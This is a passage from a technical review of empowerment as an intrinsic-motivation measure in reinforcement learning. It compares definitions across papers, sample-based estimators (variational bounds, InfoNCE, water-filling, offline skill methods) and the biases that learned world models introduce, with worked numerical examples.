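| Open-loop empowerment | Fixed action sequence, best case | Final reading | How much could the agent determine by committing in advance? | 0 |
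| Directed-information empowerment | Actions that may react, best case | All readings | How much could the agent steer events while watching them? | 1 |
| Process empowerment | Actions that may react, plus the readings along the way, best case | Final reading | How varied could the ending be while still following predictably from what came before? | 1 |
| Skill empowerment | Skill label, best case | Final state | How many endings could the agent reliably choose between? | 1 |
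| Effective empowerment (γ = 0.9) | Skill label, with the skills the agent has | State at a random future time | How different are the futures that its present skills produce? | 0 to 0.81 |

The ordering fails for one common hybrid, which computes the ordinary mutual information between the actions of an agent that reacts and the final state. Suppose the agent in the lift decides afresh each time whether it wants light or darkness, with equal probability, and always gets what it wants. Either result is equally likely to have come from red or blue, so the button pressed carries no information about the lamp, and the hybrid gives zero even though the agent has perfect control. Now suppose the buttons do nothing, the room alone determines whether the lamp is on, and the agent presses red in the left room and blue in the right out of habit. The button pressed predicts the lamp's state perfectly,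 so the hybrid gives 1 bit although the agent has no control over the lamp.

### One word in different papers

Few titles or abstracts reveal which quantity a paper measures. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) uses "empowerment" for the plain mutual information between skills and final states, and "maximal empowerment" for its highest value. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the word only for the capacity and calls the plain mutual information "on-policy empowerment".

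Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, first define empowerment as a maximum, then use the word to mean effective empowerment in the rest of the paper. Their formula is the hybrid, computed under the policies the simulated people follow. To explain it, they compare two agents locked in rooms, where only one agent has a key, and say that this agent has higher effective empowerment even if it does not choose to leave. That is true of the maximum, but under their formula a key that the agent never uses adds nothing.

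The word "discounted" is ambiguous too. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) defines "discounted empowerment" as a weighted sum of capacities at several horizons, with less weight on the longer ones. The sum is meant to avoid having to pick one horizon. It still takes the maximum at every horizon, unlike effective empowerment with a discounted random future.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes empowerment as a way to evaluate AI agents without giving them a particular goal. Garg and colleagues classify the quantity it estimates as effective empowerment. An agent that gets stuck repeating the same few steps scores low, even though it has access to the same tools and websites as a better agent. The low score is right for an evaluation of skill, because the evaluator wants to know how well the agent uses its options, but it would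 be misleading as a measure of how many options the agent has.

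## Estimating empowerment from samples

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs a table of outcome probabilities, which a robot that learns from experience doesn't have. The robot has only examples, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed, and in a continuous world it may never see the same state twice. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate empowerment from examples, mostly with neural networks. Each method introduces its own errors, and some can change which states appear most empowered.

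### Guessing the action from its result

Mutual information is symmetric, so one way to measure how far actions determine outcomes is to ask how well outcomes reveal actions:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

Here s is the starting state, A is the action or action sequence, and S′ is the resulting state. The first term is easy to compute because the agent sets its own action probabilities. The second depends on p(a | s′, s), the probability that the agent took action a, given where it started and ended. This is usually unknown, so a neural network called the *decoder* approximates it with q(a | s′, s).

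On average, a wrong guess gives the true action a lower log-probability than the correct p would. The average shortfall is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is never negative. Replacing p with q can therefore only lower the result:

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(a | s′, s)]

E is the average over the agent's trials. David Barber and Felix Agakov published this *variational lower bound* in 2003. The formula no longer contains the transition probabilities, which affect the bound only through how often each result occurs in the trials.

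In the example of the two buttons with faulty wiring, the agent presses red or green equally often and the wiring swaps the colours 10% of the time, so the true value is 0.53 bits. The bound equals this value when the decoder correctly gives a probability of 0.9 to the button that matches the light. If the decoder always gives each button a probability of 0.5, the bound is zero. If it is overconfident and gives the matching button 0.99, the bound is 0.32 bits, because its rare mistakes lower the bound sharply.

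The bound can fall below empowerment because the decoder guesses badly or because the agent does not choose its actions with the best probabilities. Belikov separates these two errors in a tutorial derivation. Both lower the estimate, so a high value is good evidence of influence, while a low value may only mean that training has not finished. This can mislead an agent that compares two rooms. If the decoder has trained a lot in one and little in the other, the second will seem to offer less influence even if it offers more.

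One could instead predict the outcome from the action, but Belikov argues that this is usually harder. In a grid world, only one action produces a given step between two cells, but an agent in the middle cell may move to any of four others. A predictor that outputs a single bell curve would center it between those four cells, where the agent never lands.

### The first neural estimator

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned the bound into an algorithm that works from images. It trains a decoder alongside a second network, the *source*, which proposes action sequences. Each round goes as follows:

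1. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, compresses the current picture into a short list of numbers.
2. The source proposes a sequence of five actions, and the agent carries it out and observes the result.
3. The decoder adjusts so that it gives the sequence just taken a higher probability, given the first and last pictures. It guesses the actions one at a time, each in light of the previous one.
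4. The source shifts towards sequences that the decoder can recognise from their results. The ideal probability of a sequence is proportional to exp(β u), where u is the average log-probability that the decoder gives it and β is a setting that stops the source from spreading out without limit.
5. A further output of the network learns the constant that makes these probabilities sum to 1. The logarithm of the constant, divided by β, is the empowerment estimate.

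Steps 3 and 4 serve the same purpose as a round of Blahut-Arimoto, which also moves probability towards sequences with distinctive outcomes. Mohamed and Rezende show that the two coincide if the decoder is exact; setting β = 1 then gives the usual update. The networks need less computation because they don't have to go through all the states, as Blahut-Arimoto does, and black-and-white images of 20×20 pixels allow 2⁴⁰⁰ of them. The networks' computation also grows only in proportion to the horizon, instead of exponentially.

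Mohamed and Rezende tested their estimates against exact values, a check that most later methods lack. They used rooms with at most 400 states, small enough to compute empowerment exactly with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. Estimated and exact empowerment both peaked at the centre of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped one, and near the doors between two rooms, so an agent heading for the peak would go to the same place using either. For the pair of rooms, the estimates were about 0.12 bits too low on average, and the exact values accounted for 90% of their variation (R² = 0.90).

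That result covers small, static rooms with reliable moves. The same paper gives maps for rooms with movable boxes, a key or flowing lava, where exact calculation quickly becomes impossible, and these maps are judged by whether they make sense. The formula guarantees a lower bound, but the final number comes from a network fitted to that bound, so an error in the fit could put the number above the true value.

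### Skill discovery

The same bound works for skills, with the decoder guessing the label Z from where the agent ends up. Gregor and his co-authors used it for skill empowerment in 2016, and their work led to research on *unsupervised skill discovery*, in which agents learn a repertoire of behaviours before anyone gives them a task.

The best-known method is DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", which Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2019. As *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of learning at several timescales, explains, DIAYN guesses the label from every state visited along the way instead of only the last one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its objective as

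E[log q(z | s)] + H(Z) + β H(A | S, Z)

The first two terms are the Barber-Agakov bound with a label in place of the action. The third rewards some randomness within each skill, so that it does not settle on one routine too early. DADS (2020) learns to predict the states that follow under each label. Bayes' rule converts these predictions into a guess about the label, so the same kind of bound applies. The predictor is also useful for planning.

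These methods were built to produce skills, which limits their use as estimators of empowerment. DIAYN's formula contains no starting state, so it gives one number for the whole agent, but an agent deciding where to go needs a number for each place. Ji and colleagues note that skill-learning methods generally assume a fixed start and maximise effective empowerment from there. They knew of no earlier work that had maximised the original form of empowerment at scale in high-dimensional, continuous settings.

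A second problem is that mutual information does not measure how far apart outcomes are. With eight labels the objective cannot exceed 3 bits, and a robot can reach that maximum by standing in eight spots a centimetre apart, if the decoder can distinguish them. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) describes this as a key limitation, and *COLLIE* (2026) notes that it can leave the agent with static behaviours. Later methods such as METRA replace mutual information with a measure that also grows with the distance between outcomes. The resulting skills cover more ground, but the new measure is not in bits and cannot serve as an estimate of empowerment.

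### Telling real outcomes from mismatched ones

*Contrastive* estimation uses a network to score pairs of actions and outcomes, without guessing actions or predicting states. Training raises the scores of pairs that occurred together and lowers the scores of pairs made by shuffling the records. After enough training, a pair's score reflects how much more often it occurs than it would by chance, and mutual information is the average of the logarithm of that ratio.

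The starting state complicates this. Suppose the shuffled outcomes come from all over a building. A robot in the kitchen is likely to be near the kitchen a few seconds later whatever it does, so a real outcome is easy to pick out even if the action made no difference. Garg and colleagues describe a version with two scores that removes this effect. One score sees the state, the action and the outcome, and the other sees only the state and the outcome:

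- with the action: log p(s₊ | s, a) − log p(s₊) + c
- without the action: log p(s₊ | s) − log p(s₊) + c

Here s₊ is a later state and c is a constant that the two scores share. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves log [p(s₊ | s, a) / p(s₊ | s)], the action's contribution. For the faulty buttons, a red light follows the red button 90% of the time and appears 50% of the time overall, so that pair contributes log₂ (0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. The rarer mismatch contributes log₂ (0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits. The average of the two, weighted by how often they occur, is 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information between button and light.

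The most popular contrastive method, InfoNCE, takes its estimate from a multiple-choice test instead. The network sees one real outcome among K candidates and divides its confidence between them. The estimate is

log₂ K + E[log₂ (share given to the real outcome)]

A share is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero, and the estimate cannot exceed log₂ K. With one real outcome and seven comparison samples, the limit is 3 bits, even for an agent that controls a million outcomes. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof that the InfoNCE value is a lower bound on mutual information.

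InfoNCE also underestimates mutual information when the true value is below its limit. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the true value is 2 bits, the estimate is at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 with 64. The paper's formula implies that the estimate shrinks high values more than low ones, which distorts comparisons between states. On the noise-free grid, two-step empowerment is 3.70 bits in the middle and 2.58 in the corner, a gap of 1.12 bits. With eight candidates, the InfoNCE estimates are at most 2.38 and 1.88 bits, so the gap shrinks to half a bit even without training error.

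The two-score method uses its learned scores directly, but InfoNCE can't escape the limit this way because its multiple-choice test shows only which candidate scores highest. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change any answer, so their absolute size carries no information. Ryu and colleagues add "none of the candidates is real" as a possible answer, which gives the scores a definite scale. In their tests, this produced the most accurate estimates of mutual information.

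*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that the proof of the lower bound requires comparison samples drawn independently from the true overall distribution. If the samples depend on one another, the estimate may be above or below the true value. Recordings of a moving robot contain long runs of similar states, so meeting this condition takes some care.

A different formula, the Donsker-Varadhan bound, has no built-in limit. It takes the average score f of the real pairs and subtracts the logarithm of the average of exp(f) over mismatched pairs. Because of the exponential, one mismatched pair with a very high score can dominate the second average. If that pair is rare, the sample will probably not include it. The network can then keep raising its scores without penalty, and the estimate climbs above the true value. Poole and colleagues found that when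 mutual information is large, the methods they tested give estimates that are either systematically too low or highly variable.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no better formula can remove the problem entirely. If a method uses N samples to compute a lower bound that holds with 99% confidence for any distribution, that bound will almost always be below 2 ln N + 5 nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). For a thousand samples this limit is about 27 bits, far more than any value on the grids above, so it doesn't matter in small problems. It does rule out certifying hundreds of bits, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the bound. Methods that assume something about the distribution can exceed the limit.

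### Fitting a channel with a known capacity

One such assumption is that outcomes depend on actions in a straight line, plus bell-shaped noise:

O = G(s) A + η

Here A is the list of numbers that make up the action sequence, O is the outcome, η is the noise, and G(s) is a grid of numbers, a matrix, that depends on the starting state. If G(s) is known, the capacity follows from a textbook calculation. The matrix splits into independent directions, each with a *gain* σᵢ that says how strongly effort in that direction moves the outcome. With noise of unit size, empowerment is

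E(s) = max ½ Σ log₂ (1 + σᵢ² pᵢ)

The maximum is over ways of dividing a fixed total effort P, called *power*, among the directions, with pᵢ going to direction i. Power must be limited because an agent that could push infinitely hard could send unlimited information through any amount of noise.

A procedure called *water-filling* finds the best division of power. It works like pouring an amount P of water into a row of connected containers, where the floor of container i is at height 1/σᵢ², so strong directions have low floors. The depth of water in each container is the power for that direction. For example, with gains of 2, 1 and 0.25 in three directions and a total power of 1, the floors are at 0.25, 1 and 16, and the water settles at a height of 1.125. The first direction gets 0.875, the second 0.125 and the third nothing, which gives 1.17 bits. Dividing the power equally would give only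 0.83 bits, because a third of it would go to the weakest direction, where it has little effect.

Salge and his colleagues used this calculation in 2013 for systems whose equations they knew. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) extended it to systems whose equations are unknown. The method trains one network to compress each observation into a short list of learned coordinates, which is a point in a *latent* space, and another to compress action sequences. A third network takes the compressed starting state and outputs the matrix G. The method trains all three together so that the originals can be reconstructed from the compressed versions, and so that G times the compressed actions predicts the compressed outcome. The effect of actions is linear in the latent space, but G can vary with the starting state in any way the network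 can learn. Water-filling then gives the capacity without a search over actions.

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with four others on a hinged pendulum, for which a formula for G is available. Empowerment should peak when the pendulum stands upright, since gravity then helps it fall either way. Their Gaussian method and one by Karl and colleagues produced maps like the reference, while Mohamed and Rezende's algorithm, DIAYN and DADS did not. All five had succeeded on an easier task, a ball in a box. When the input was a pair of 64×64 images, the Gaussian method still gave a map close to the reference, and Mohamed and Rezende's algorithm again failed to assign a high value to the upright position.

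The comparison somewhat favours the Gaussian method, because the reference map is also a linear approximation with added Gaussian noise. Zhao and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, but this holds only to the extent that the learned linear channel is correct. For example, a door that opens only under a hard push does not respond linearly to force, so the learned coordinates have to account for the nonlinearity. If they don't, the estimate can be too high or too low, whereas a lower bound cannot be too high.

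The estimate also requires choosing a size for the noise. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2019), a workshop paper that preceded the method, assumes noise of unit size in the latent space. Stretching the latent coordinates would then raise every gain, and with it the number of bits, without any change in the world. The 2020 maps are normalised for comparison, so they test how empowerment varies between states but not its absolute value.

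*C-STEP* (2026) argues that the size of the added noise does not matter for choosing between states. For a noise-free system with a single outcome variable, it treats small added noise as subtracting the same constant from every state's capacity, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The argument does not hold for states that differ in how many directions the agent controls. Suppose one state offers a single direction with a gain of 4 and another offers two directions with a gain of 2 each, with a total power of 1 in both cases. With unit noise, the first state has 2.04 bits and the second 1.58. If the noise variance is a hundred times smaller, the first has 5.32 bits and the second 7.65, so the ranking reverses. The method is still used, for example in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, which applies water-filling to a linear channel and adds sensor noise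 to keep the capacity finite.

### Working from recordings alone

In most of these methods, the agent has to carry out a skill before the decoder can be used to test whether the result is distinctive. This is impossible with a fixed set of recordings, such as logs from robots that people steered by hand, because the recordings aren't labeled with the skill, if any, that the robot was following. Garg and colleagues (2026) present the first method for estimating maximal empowerment from such data.

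They rely on the fact that effective empowerment depends on a set of skills only through the states that each skill would visit. A program can work this out without running the skill, by joining up single recorded steps. Let p^z(s₊ | s, a) be the probability that an agent in state s, which takes action a and then follows skill z, is in state s₊ at a random future time. With the discount γ that sets how far ahead that time tends to be,

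p^z(s₊ | s, a) = (1 − γ) · [1 if s₊ = s, otherwise 0] + γ · E[p^z(s₊ | s′)]

The random time is either now, with probability 1 − γ, or later. If it is later, the answer is the same quantity computed from the next state s′, which is in the recording. Reinforcement learning uses the same method to estimate future reward from single steps. Garg and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so the random time is 99 steps ahead on average.

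The method trains three things at once, for a million steps:

1. *Where each skill leads.* Two networks learn the probabilities above, one with the first action specified and one without. They place states in a space of 256 learned coordinates and represent the futures of each skill as a bell-shaped cloud of fixed width, so that a program can easily draw samples from it. A random recorded state almost never equals the current state exactly, so the training includes extra examples in which it does. Otherwise the first term of the equation would never come into play.
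2. *What each skill does.* A policy takes a state and one of 50 labels and outputs an action. At each state, training shifts a skill's action in whatever direction makes its future states easier to distinguish from those of the other 49.
3. *How far skills may stray.* A penalty pulls the actions towards those in the recordings, because the predictions are unreliable for actions that nobody ever took.

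The estimate for a state then comes from drawing future states for each skill and averaging

log₂ [ V^z(s₊ | s) / mean of V(s₊ | s) over all 50 skills ]

where V^z is the learned probability for skill z. If only one skill leads to the sampled state, the ratio is 50 and contributes 5.64 bits. If all skills are equally likely to lead there, the ratio is 1 and contributes nothing. The labels are always equally frequent, which costs less than it may seem. Ji and colleagues prove for a continuous range of labels that this involves no loss, since a behaviour that deserves more weight can simply occupy more labels.

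Like other versions of empowerment in continuous worlds, this one needs some noise. Without it, every state where the skills could separate at all would score 0.99 × log₂ 50 = 5.59 bits. Garg and colleagues add a little noise to each action, which makes nearby paths overlap. When they varied the noise between 0.0001 and 0.1 on one maze, the estimate barely changed. This is reassuring, but it also suggests that most of the overlap comes from the fixed width of the clouds, which is built into the model.

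### What the maps look like

Garg and colleagues tested the method on OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks with recordings. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the estimate peaks at the two corridor junctions and falls in corners and dead ends. In an open arena with a ball, it peaks around the ball, where the robot can approach, dribble or walk away. In a second maze, where one-way teleporters lead to random exits, the estimate should and does drop sharply at each entrance, because the robot can't control where it comes out.

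They also tracked the estimate over time. It rises as the robot walks up to the ball, drops sharply at the kick, stays low while the ball rolls away, and rises again when the robot catches up. For a robot arm with a block, the estimate rises as the gripper approaches the block and falls once the arm lifts it. Garg and colleagues explain the fall by saying that the gripper has to stay closed to hold the block, which leaves fewer ways to act. This is plausible, but a rise would have been just as easy to explain, since an arm that holds a block can choose where to put it.

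The maps depend on the recordings and on the strength of the penalty for departing from them. One set of recordings for the ball arena consists of short fragments, and nearly all those near the ball show the robot dribbling. With the usual penalty of 0.001, the estimate peaks at the ball. With a penalty of 0.01 on the same data, it dips there, because every skill copies the dribbling and so the skills become indistinguishable. Penalties within a range of about a factor of ten give good maps, but Garg and colleagues judge a map good if it shows the expected pattern. In an unfamiliar environment, there would be no expected pattern to guide the choice of penalty.

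### Four alternatives on the same data

For comparison, Garg and colleagues adapted four existing estimators to work from recordings. None produced a comparable map.

| Estimator | What it measures | Highest possible value (bits) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two contrastive scores | Influence of one action | No fixed limit | Noisy, with only the coarse trends |
| InfoNCE with 7 comparison actions | Influence of one action | 3 | Failed to recover the pattern |
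| Donsker-Varadhan bound | Influence of one action | No fixed limit | Virtually unbounded values |
| DADS with 15 labels | Information between label and outcome | 3.91 | At its maximum almost everywhere |
| Garg and colleagues' method | Information between skill and outcome | 5.64 | Peaks at junctions and the ball |

The Donsker-Varadhan failure is what theory predicts. The adapted version trained with seven mismatched pairs at a time, and these would rarely include the unusual pair that should have limited its scores.

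DADS fails for a different reason. The original method chooses a label first and then acts on it. The adapted version has no policy, so it assigns labels afterwards, based on where the recorded robot started and ended. It can sort almost any varied set of outcomes into 15 groups so that the labels predict the outcomes very well. At a random teleporter, it could give each exit its own label, and the estimate would imply that the agent fully controlled which exit it came out of. The symmetry of mutual information makes it possible to guess actions from outcomes, but it doesn't prevent this error. The estimate measures influence only if the label is chosen before the outcome occurs.

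The comparison is less direct for the other three, which measure how much a single recorded action reveals about the future under whatever behaviour the recordings contain. A single step by a walking robot has little effect on where it will be 99 steps later, so even a perfect estimate of this quantity would give a different map from one based on whole skills. The poor results of these three methods show that they are bad substitutes for skill empowerment on this data, but are weaker evidence of how well they estimate their own targets.

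The true values in these tasks are unknown, because computing them would require a search over all possible policies in a continuous world. Garg and colleagues therefore judge the maps by eye, in environments whose layout suggests where empowerment should be high. This check can expose an estimator that is stuck at its maximum or has no structure, but it can't show whether a junction offers 3 bits or 4, or whether the method ranks two ordinary stretches of corridor correctly. The exploration experiment in the same paper is an indirect test, since a bonus can help a robot find its way even if it is an inaccurate estimate of empowerment. A stricter test would be to run the method on recordings from a small grid and compare its estimates with exact values from Blahut-Arimoto, as Mohamed and Rezende did for their method.

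## How a learned world model changes the estimate

An agent that computes its empowerment from a learned world model gets the capacity of the model, which can differ from the capacity of the world. The calculation won't show a difference, because the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm runs on any table of probabilities, accurate or not.

An agent overestimates its empowerment if its learned model is overconfident, and underestimates it if the model is too uncertain. In the example of the two buttons, faulty wiring swaps the colours 10% of the time, so the agent's empowerment is 0.53 bits. If its model has learned an error rate of 5%, the agent computes 0.71 bits. If the model has learned 30%, the agent computes 0.12 bits, and if the model's predictions do not depend on the button, the agent computes zero.

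The estimate can also be right when the model is badly wrong. Suppose the model swaps the two buttons and predicts a green light nine times in ten after the red button. The model's capacity is still 0.53 bits, the true value, but an agent that relied on it would get the wrong colour nine times in ten.

### Too few samples

The simplest world model is a table of how often each outcome followed each action. With few samples, such a table overestimates influence on average. For example, an agent might have 5 actions and 25 possible outcomes, all equally likely whatever it does. If it tries each action 20 times, it will see only about 14 of the outcomes for each action, and a different set each time. In the table, each action then seems to have its own typical outcomes, so the outcome seems to reveal which action the agent took.

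A standard approximation for the excess, in bits, is

(number of actions − 1) × (number of outcomes − 1) / (2N ln 2)

where N is the total number of samples. With 100 samples this comes to 4 × 24 / 139, or about 0.7 bits, although the true value is zero. With 1,000 samples it falls to 0.07 bits. Maximising over the action probabilities can only increase the excess, because the maximum favours whichever actions happened to look most distinctive.

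Longer horizons make the problem worse. Five actions give 125 three-step sequences, so 100 trials can't cover every sequence even once. A sequence tried only once looks reliable because it has had only one outcome. The random teleporter with 100 exits is an extreme case. If the agent tries each of five actions once, it comes out at five different exits nine times in ten. Its table then gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits for a place where it has no influence. A variational lower bound avoids this overestimate if the agent tests its decoder on trials that it did not use for training.

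Errors that average out over all states do little harm when the estimates serve only as a rough map, but they matter more when an agent goes wherever the estimate is highest. Suppose ten rooms each offer 2 bits, and the estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a bit. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 2.8 bits on average, and the agent will head for that room although it is no better than the others. The more places the agent compares, the more its choice depends on the model's errors. With a hundred rooms, the highest estimate averages about 3.25 bits.

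If the agent keeps learning, it gathers data in the overrated room and the error there shrinks. It has no reason to visit a room that the model underrates, so that error can last indefinitely. An agent that learns only from fixed recordings can't correct either error.

Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, notes that modelling errors may lead an empowerment-seeking agent to prefer states where its own actions raise uncertainty. Kobayashi sees this as possibly beneficial, since the agent then collects data that its model needs. The method compares two learned predictors, one that takes the action into account and one that does not, and measures influence as the average divergence between them. Any disagreement between the predictors that doesn't come from the action's effect raises the estimate further. Suppose the buttons do nothing and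 the light is red half the time. If one predictor has correctly learned 50% and the other has learned 70%, the divergence is 0.13 bits, although the true influence is zero.

### Models that ignore the action

A large dataset does not help if its actions vary little. Many recent world models for robots are video generators that take an image and a commanded action and produce the images that should follow. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, found that models trained on successful demonstrations tend to show the expert's success whatever the command. If the command would make the robot miss, the video may still show it getting closer to its goal.

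An expert nearly always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose an expert presses the red button 99 times in 100, with the same faulty wiring as before. The recordings then contain only 0.025 bits of mutual information between button and light, compared with 0.53 bits if the expert had pressed the two buttons equally often. A model that ignores the button therefore loses at most 0.025 bits of accuracy per prediction. Because training rewards only accurate predictions, it does almost nothing to make the model learn what the buttons do.

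Bateman and colleagues measure how well a model uses the action by comparing its errors with and without it:

Î = E[ D(p(·|s,a) ‖ p̂(·|s)) − D(p(·|s,a) ‖ p̂(·|s,a)) ]

Here p gives the true transition probabilities and p̂ gives the model's. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch used to derive the variational bound. The prediction without the action, p̂(·|s), is the model's prediction averaged over the actions that the policy would take. This avoids using a second predictor that might be inconsistent with the model. The score is high if knowing the action makes the model's prediction much more accurate.

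Their main theorem is that this score cannot exceed the true mutual information between actions and next states, for the same states and the same policy:

Î ≤ I(A; S′ | S)

The proof takes three steps:

1. The term log p(s′|s,a) appears in both divergences and cancels. This leaves Î = E[log p̂(s′|s,a) − log p̂(s′|s)], averaged over what really happens.
2. By Bayes' rule, p̂(s′|s,a) / p̂(s′|s) = q̂(a|s,s′) / π(a|s). Here π is the policy and q̂ is the probability that the model implies for an action once the result is known. The true probabilities obey the same rule, with q in place of q̂. So Î = E[log q̂(a|s,s′) − log π(a|s)] and I = E[log q(a|s,s′) − log π(a|s)].
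3. Subtracting gives I − Î = E[log q(a|s,s′) − log q̂(a|s,s′)]. This is an average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative.

This is the variational lower bound again, with the world model in the role of the decoder.

The theorem limits a score that depends on true outcomes, but not the capacity an agent computes from the model alone. The table compares the two for the faulty buttons, where the true error rate is 10% and the agent presses both buttons equally often.

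| Error rate in the model | Capacity of the model (bits) | Score on true outcomes (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% (buttons reversed) | 0.53 | −2.00 |

The score is highest for the correct model and lower for models that are more or less confident, while the capacity keeps rising with confidence. The model with a 5% error rate expresses more influence than exists, and Bateman and colleagues' theorem shows that testing against real outcomes exposes the excess. Their summary of the theorem, as a bound on the influence that any model trained on the data can express, is too strong because this model exceeds the bound.

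The theorem also does not cover situations outside the recordings. A model might still predict the effect of an action that was never tried in one situation from its effects in others, as a person who has seen many light switches can guess what a new one does. Bateman and colleagues allow for this, and their claim that more expert data will not supply the missing consequences assumes that the model cannot extrapolate this way.

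### Choosing which data to collect

Bateman and colleagues then looked for behaviour that would produce better data. Choosing a policy to maximise the bound at each state is the same problem as computing one-step empowerment, so a robot can gather informative data by trying actions with distinguishable results. Their algorithm, Action Influence Maximization, gives each recorded step the reward

r = log q(a|s,s′) − log β(a|s) + log ρ(s) − log d(s)

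The first two terms reward actions that are easier to identify from their results than from the situation alone. Here, β is the behaviour in the data so far. The other two terms reward states that are rarer in the data (d) than in the set of states where the model should work (ρ). The program learns these probabilities from the data, trains a policy on the reward, collects a hundred episodes and repeats the process.

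Push-T, the harder of the two test tasks, requires a simulated arm to push a T-shaped block to a target. A trained program produced the demonstrations. Bateman and colleagues measured recall, the share of an object's true pixels that the predicted video also assigns to that object. After five rounds, they had added 500 episodes to about 3,000 demonstrations. The resulting model predicted the tip of the arm as well as a model trained on 300,000 demonstrations, about 85 times as much data. Adding episodes of random movement, recovery from mistakes or standard curiosity-driven exploration brought no comparable gain.

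That match holds when the arm follows a weak policy that imitates the demonstrations. When the arm instead pushes the block away from the target, the model only approaches the level of one trained on 19,000 demonstrations. A second evaluation used sharper images and predicted 33 steps ahead instead of 10. It also measured recall for the block:

| Training data | Arm tip, imitating policy | Block, imitating policy | Arm tip, pushing away | Block, pushing away |
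|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 demonstrations | 0.267 | 0.322 | 0.297 | 0.190 |
| 3,000 demonstrations and 500 chosen episodes | 0.485 | 0.403 | 0.375 | 0.201 |
| 300,000 demonstrations | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.332 | 0.282 |

The chosen episodes greatly improve predictions of the arm's motion, which the commands control directly. They improve predictions of the block's motion less, and the large set of demonstrations still gives much better predictions of where the block goes when the arm pushes it away. An agent using the improved model would therefore estimate its control over its own body well, but its control over objects less accurately.

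It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the mutual-information part of the reward. When Bateman and colleagues repeated the collection without it, recall for arm and block together under the imitating policy was still 0.344. One explanation they offer for their data's success is that collection starts from the expert's behaviour and spreads outward, whereas other methods leave isolated patches of experience that the model can't connect. The experiment supports the claim that a small amount of well-chosen data can be more useful than a large amount of expert data, but it doesn't show that maximising action information is the reason.

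In a simpler test on a grid of four rooms, Bateman and colleagues could check every state and action. Across models trained on different kinds and amounts of data, the score Î correlated almost perfectly with how accurately the model simulated the grid (r = 0.979). Random actions from random starting positions produced the best data. Random actions from a fixed start did much worse, so the variety of starting points mattered as well as the variety of actions.

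### Errors over several steps

To estimate influence further ahead, an agent usually feeds each prediction back into the model as the start of the next. Jung and colleagues did this with Gaussian processes, a regression method that returns a bell curve for each prediction, narrow near recorded data and wide far from it. They passed only the centre of each curve to the next step. The final prediction therefore includes only the last step's uncertainty, which makes the future look more predictable than it is. They judged this error negligible at their horizons of three to five steps.

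Counting only the last step's prediction error can matter when a model is less accurate. Suppose the agent's choices give a single outcome variable a variance of 9 after five steps, and each step adds an independent prediction error with a variance of 1. If the agent counts only the last step's error, the capacity formula for a linear channel gives ½ log₂ (1 + 9) = 1.66 bits. Counting all five errors raises the error variance to 5 and reduces the result to ½ log₂ (1 + 9/5) = 0.74 bits.

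Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VIScore*, correct for this in world models that predict compressed states instead of pictures. They start from an expert's action sequence, vary it slightly, and record how far the predicted end state moves. The formula is

m = ½ log det(I + E⁻¹S)

Here S describes the spread of end states that the actions cause, E describes the model's prediction error, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction error serves as the channel's noise, so the measure counts only futures that differ by more than the model's inaccuracy. Wu and colleagues scale up the one-step error until its total size matches the error they observe over the whole prediction. They assume the error keeps the same direction as it grows, and say their experiments could not detect the bias that would result if it didn't.

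Within each of three tasks, this capacity predicted well how often a robot succeeded when it planned with different saved versions of the models, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.86. The correlation fell to 0.40 when the tasks were pooled, and it was only 0.12 for models built by four other methods. A given number of bits therefore doesn't mean the same thing in different models. The benefit of extra capacity also levelled off, at about 85 bits in one task and 186 in another.

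Wu and colleagues also measured how often a planner exploits the model's mistakes. They took an action sequence that an expert had carried out and set its actual end state as the goal. They then ran a small search inside the model for a different sequence that would end closer to that goal. In a perfect model, the expert's sequence would reach the goal exactly, so any improvement the search finds probably comes from a model error. In the models they used to develop the test, a low rate of such improvements by itself correlated strongly with success across tasks (0.89). An agent that searches its model for high empowerment runs a similar risk, although the study covers only planners with a given goal.

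### Hidden state, ignorance and randomness

Even an agent with a perfect model may not know what state it is in. It can then keep a *belief*, which gives a probability for each possible hidden state, and compute its empowerment from that belief. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote write this as

C(s, b) = max I(Aⁿ; O | s, b)

where s is the part of the state that the agent can see and b is its belief about the rest. In their grid with two food sources, the agent can tell whether a source contains food only by standing on it. In one version, a full source keeps its food with probability 0.8 at each step and an empty one refills with probability 0.2. An agent that leaves a full source is 80% sure after one step that the food is still there, and only 54% sure after five. If it plans to return, it can't predict whether it will gain energy, and this uncertainty counts against its empowerment.

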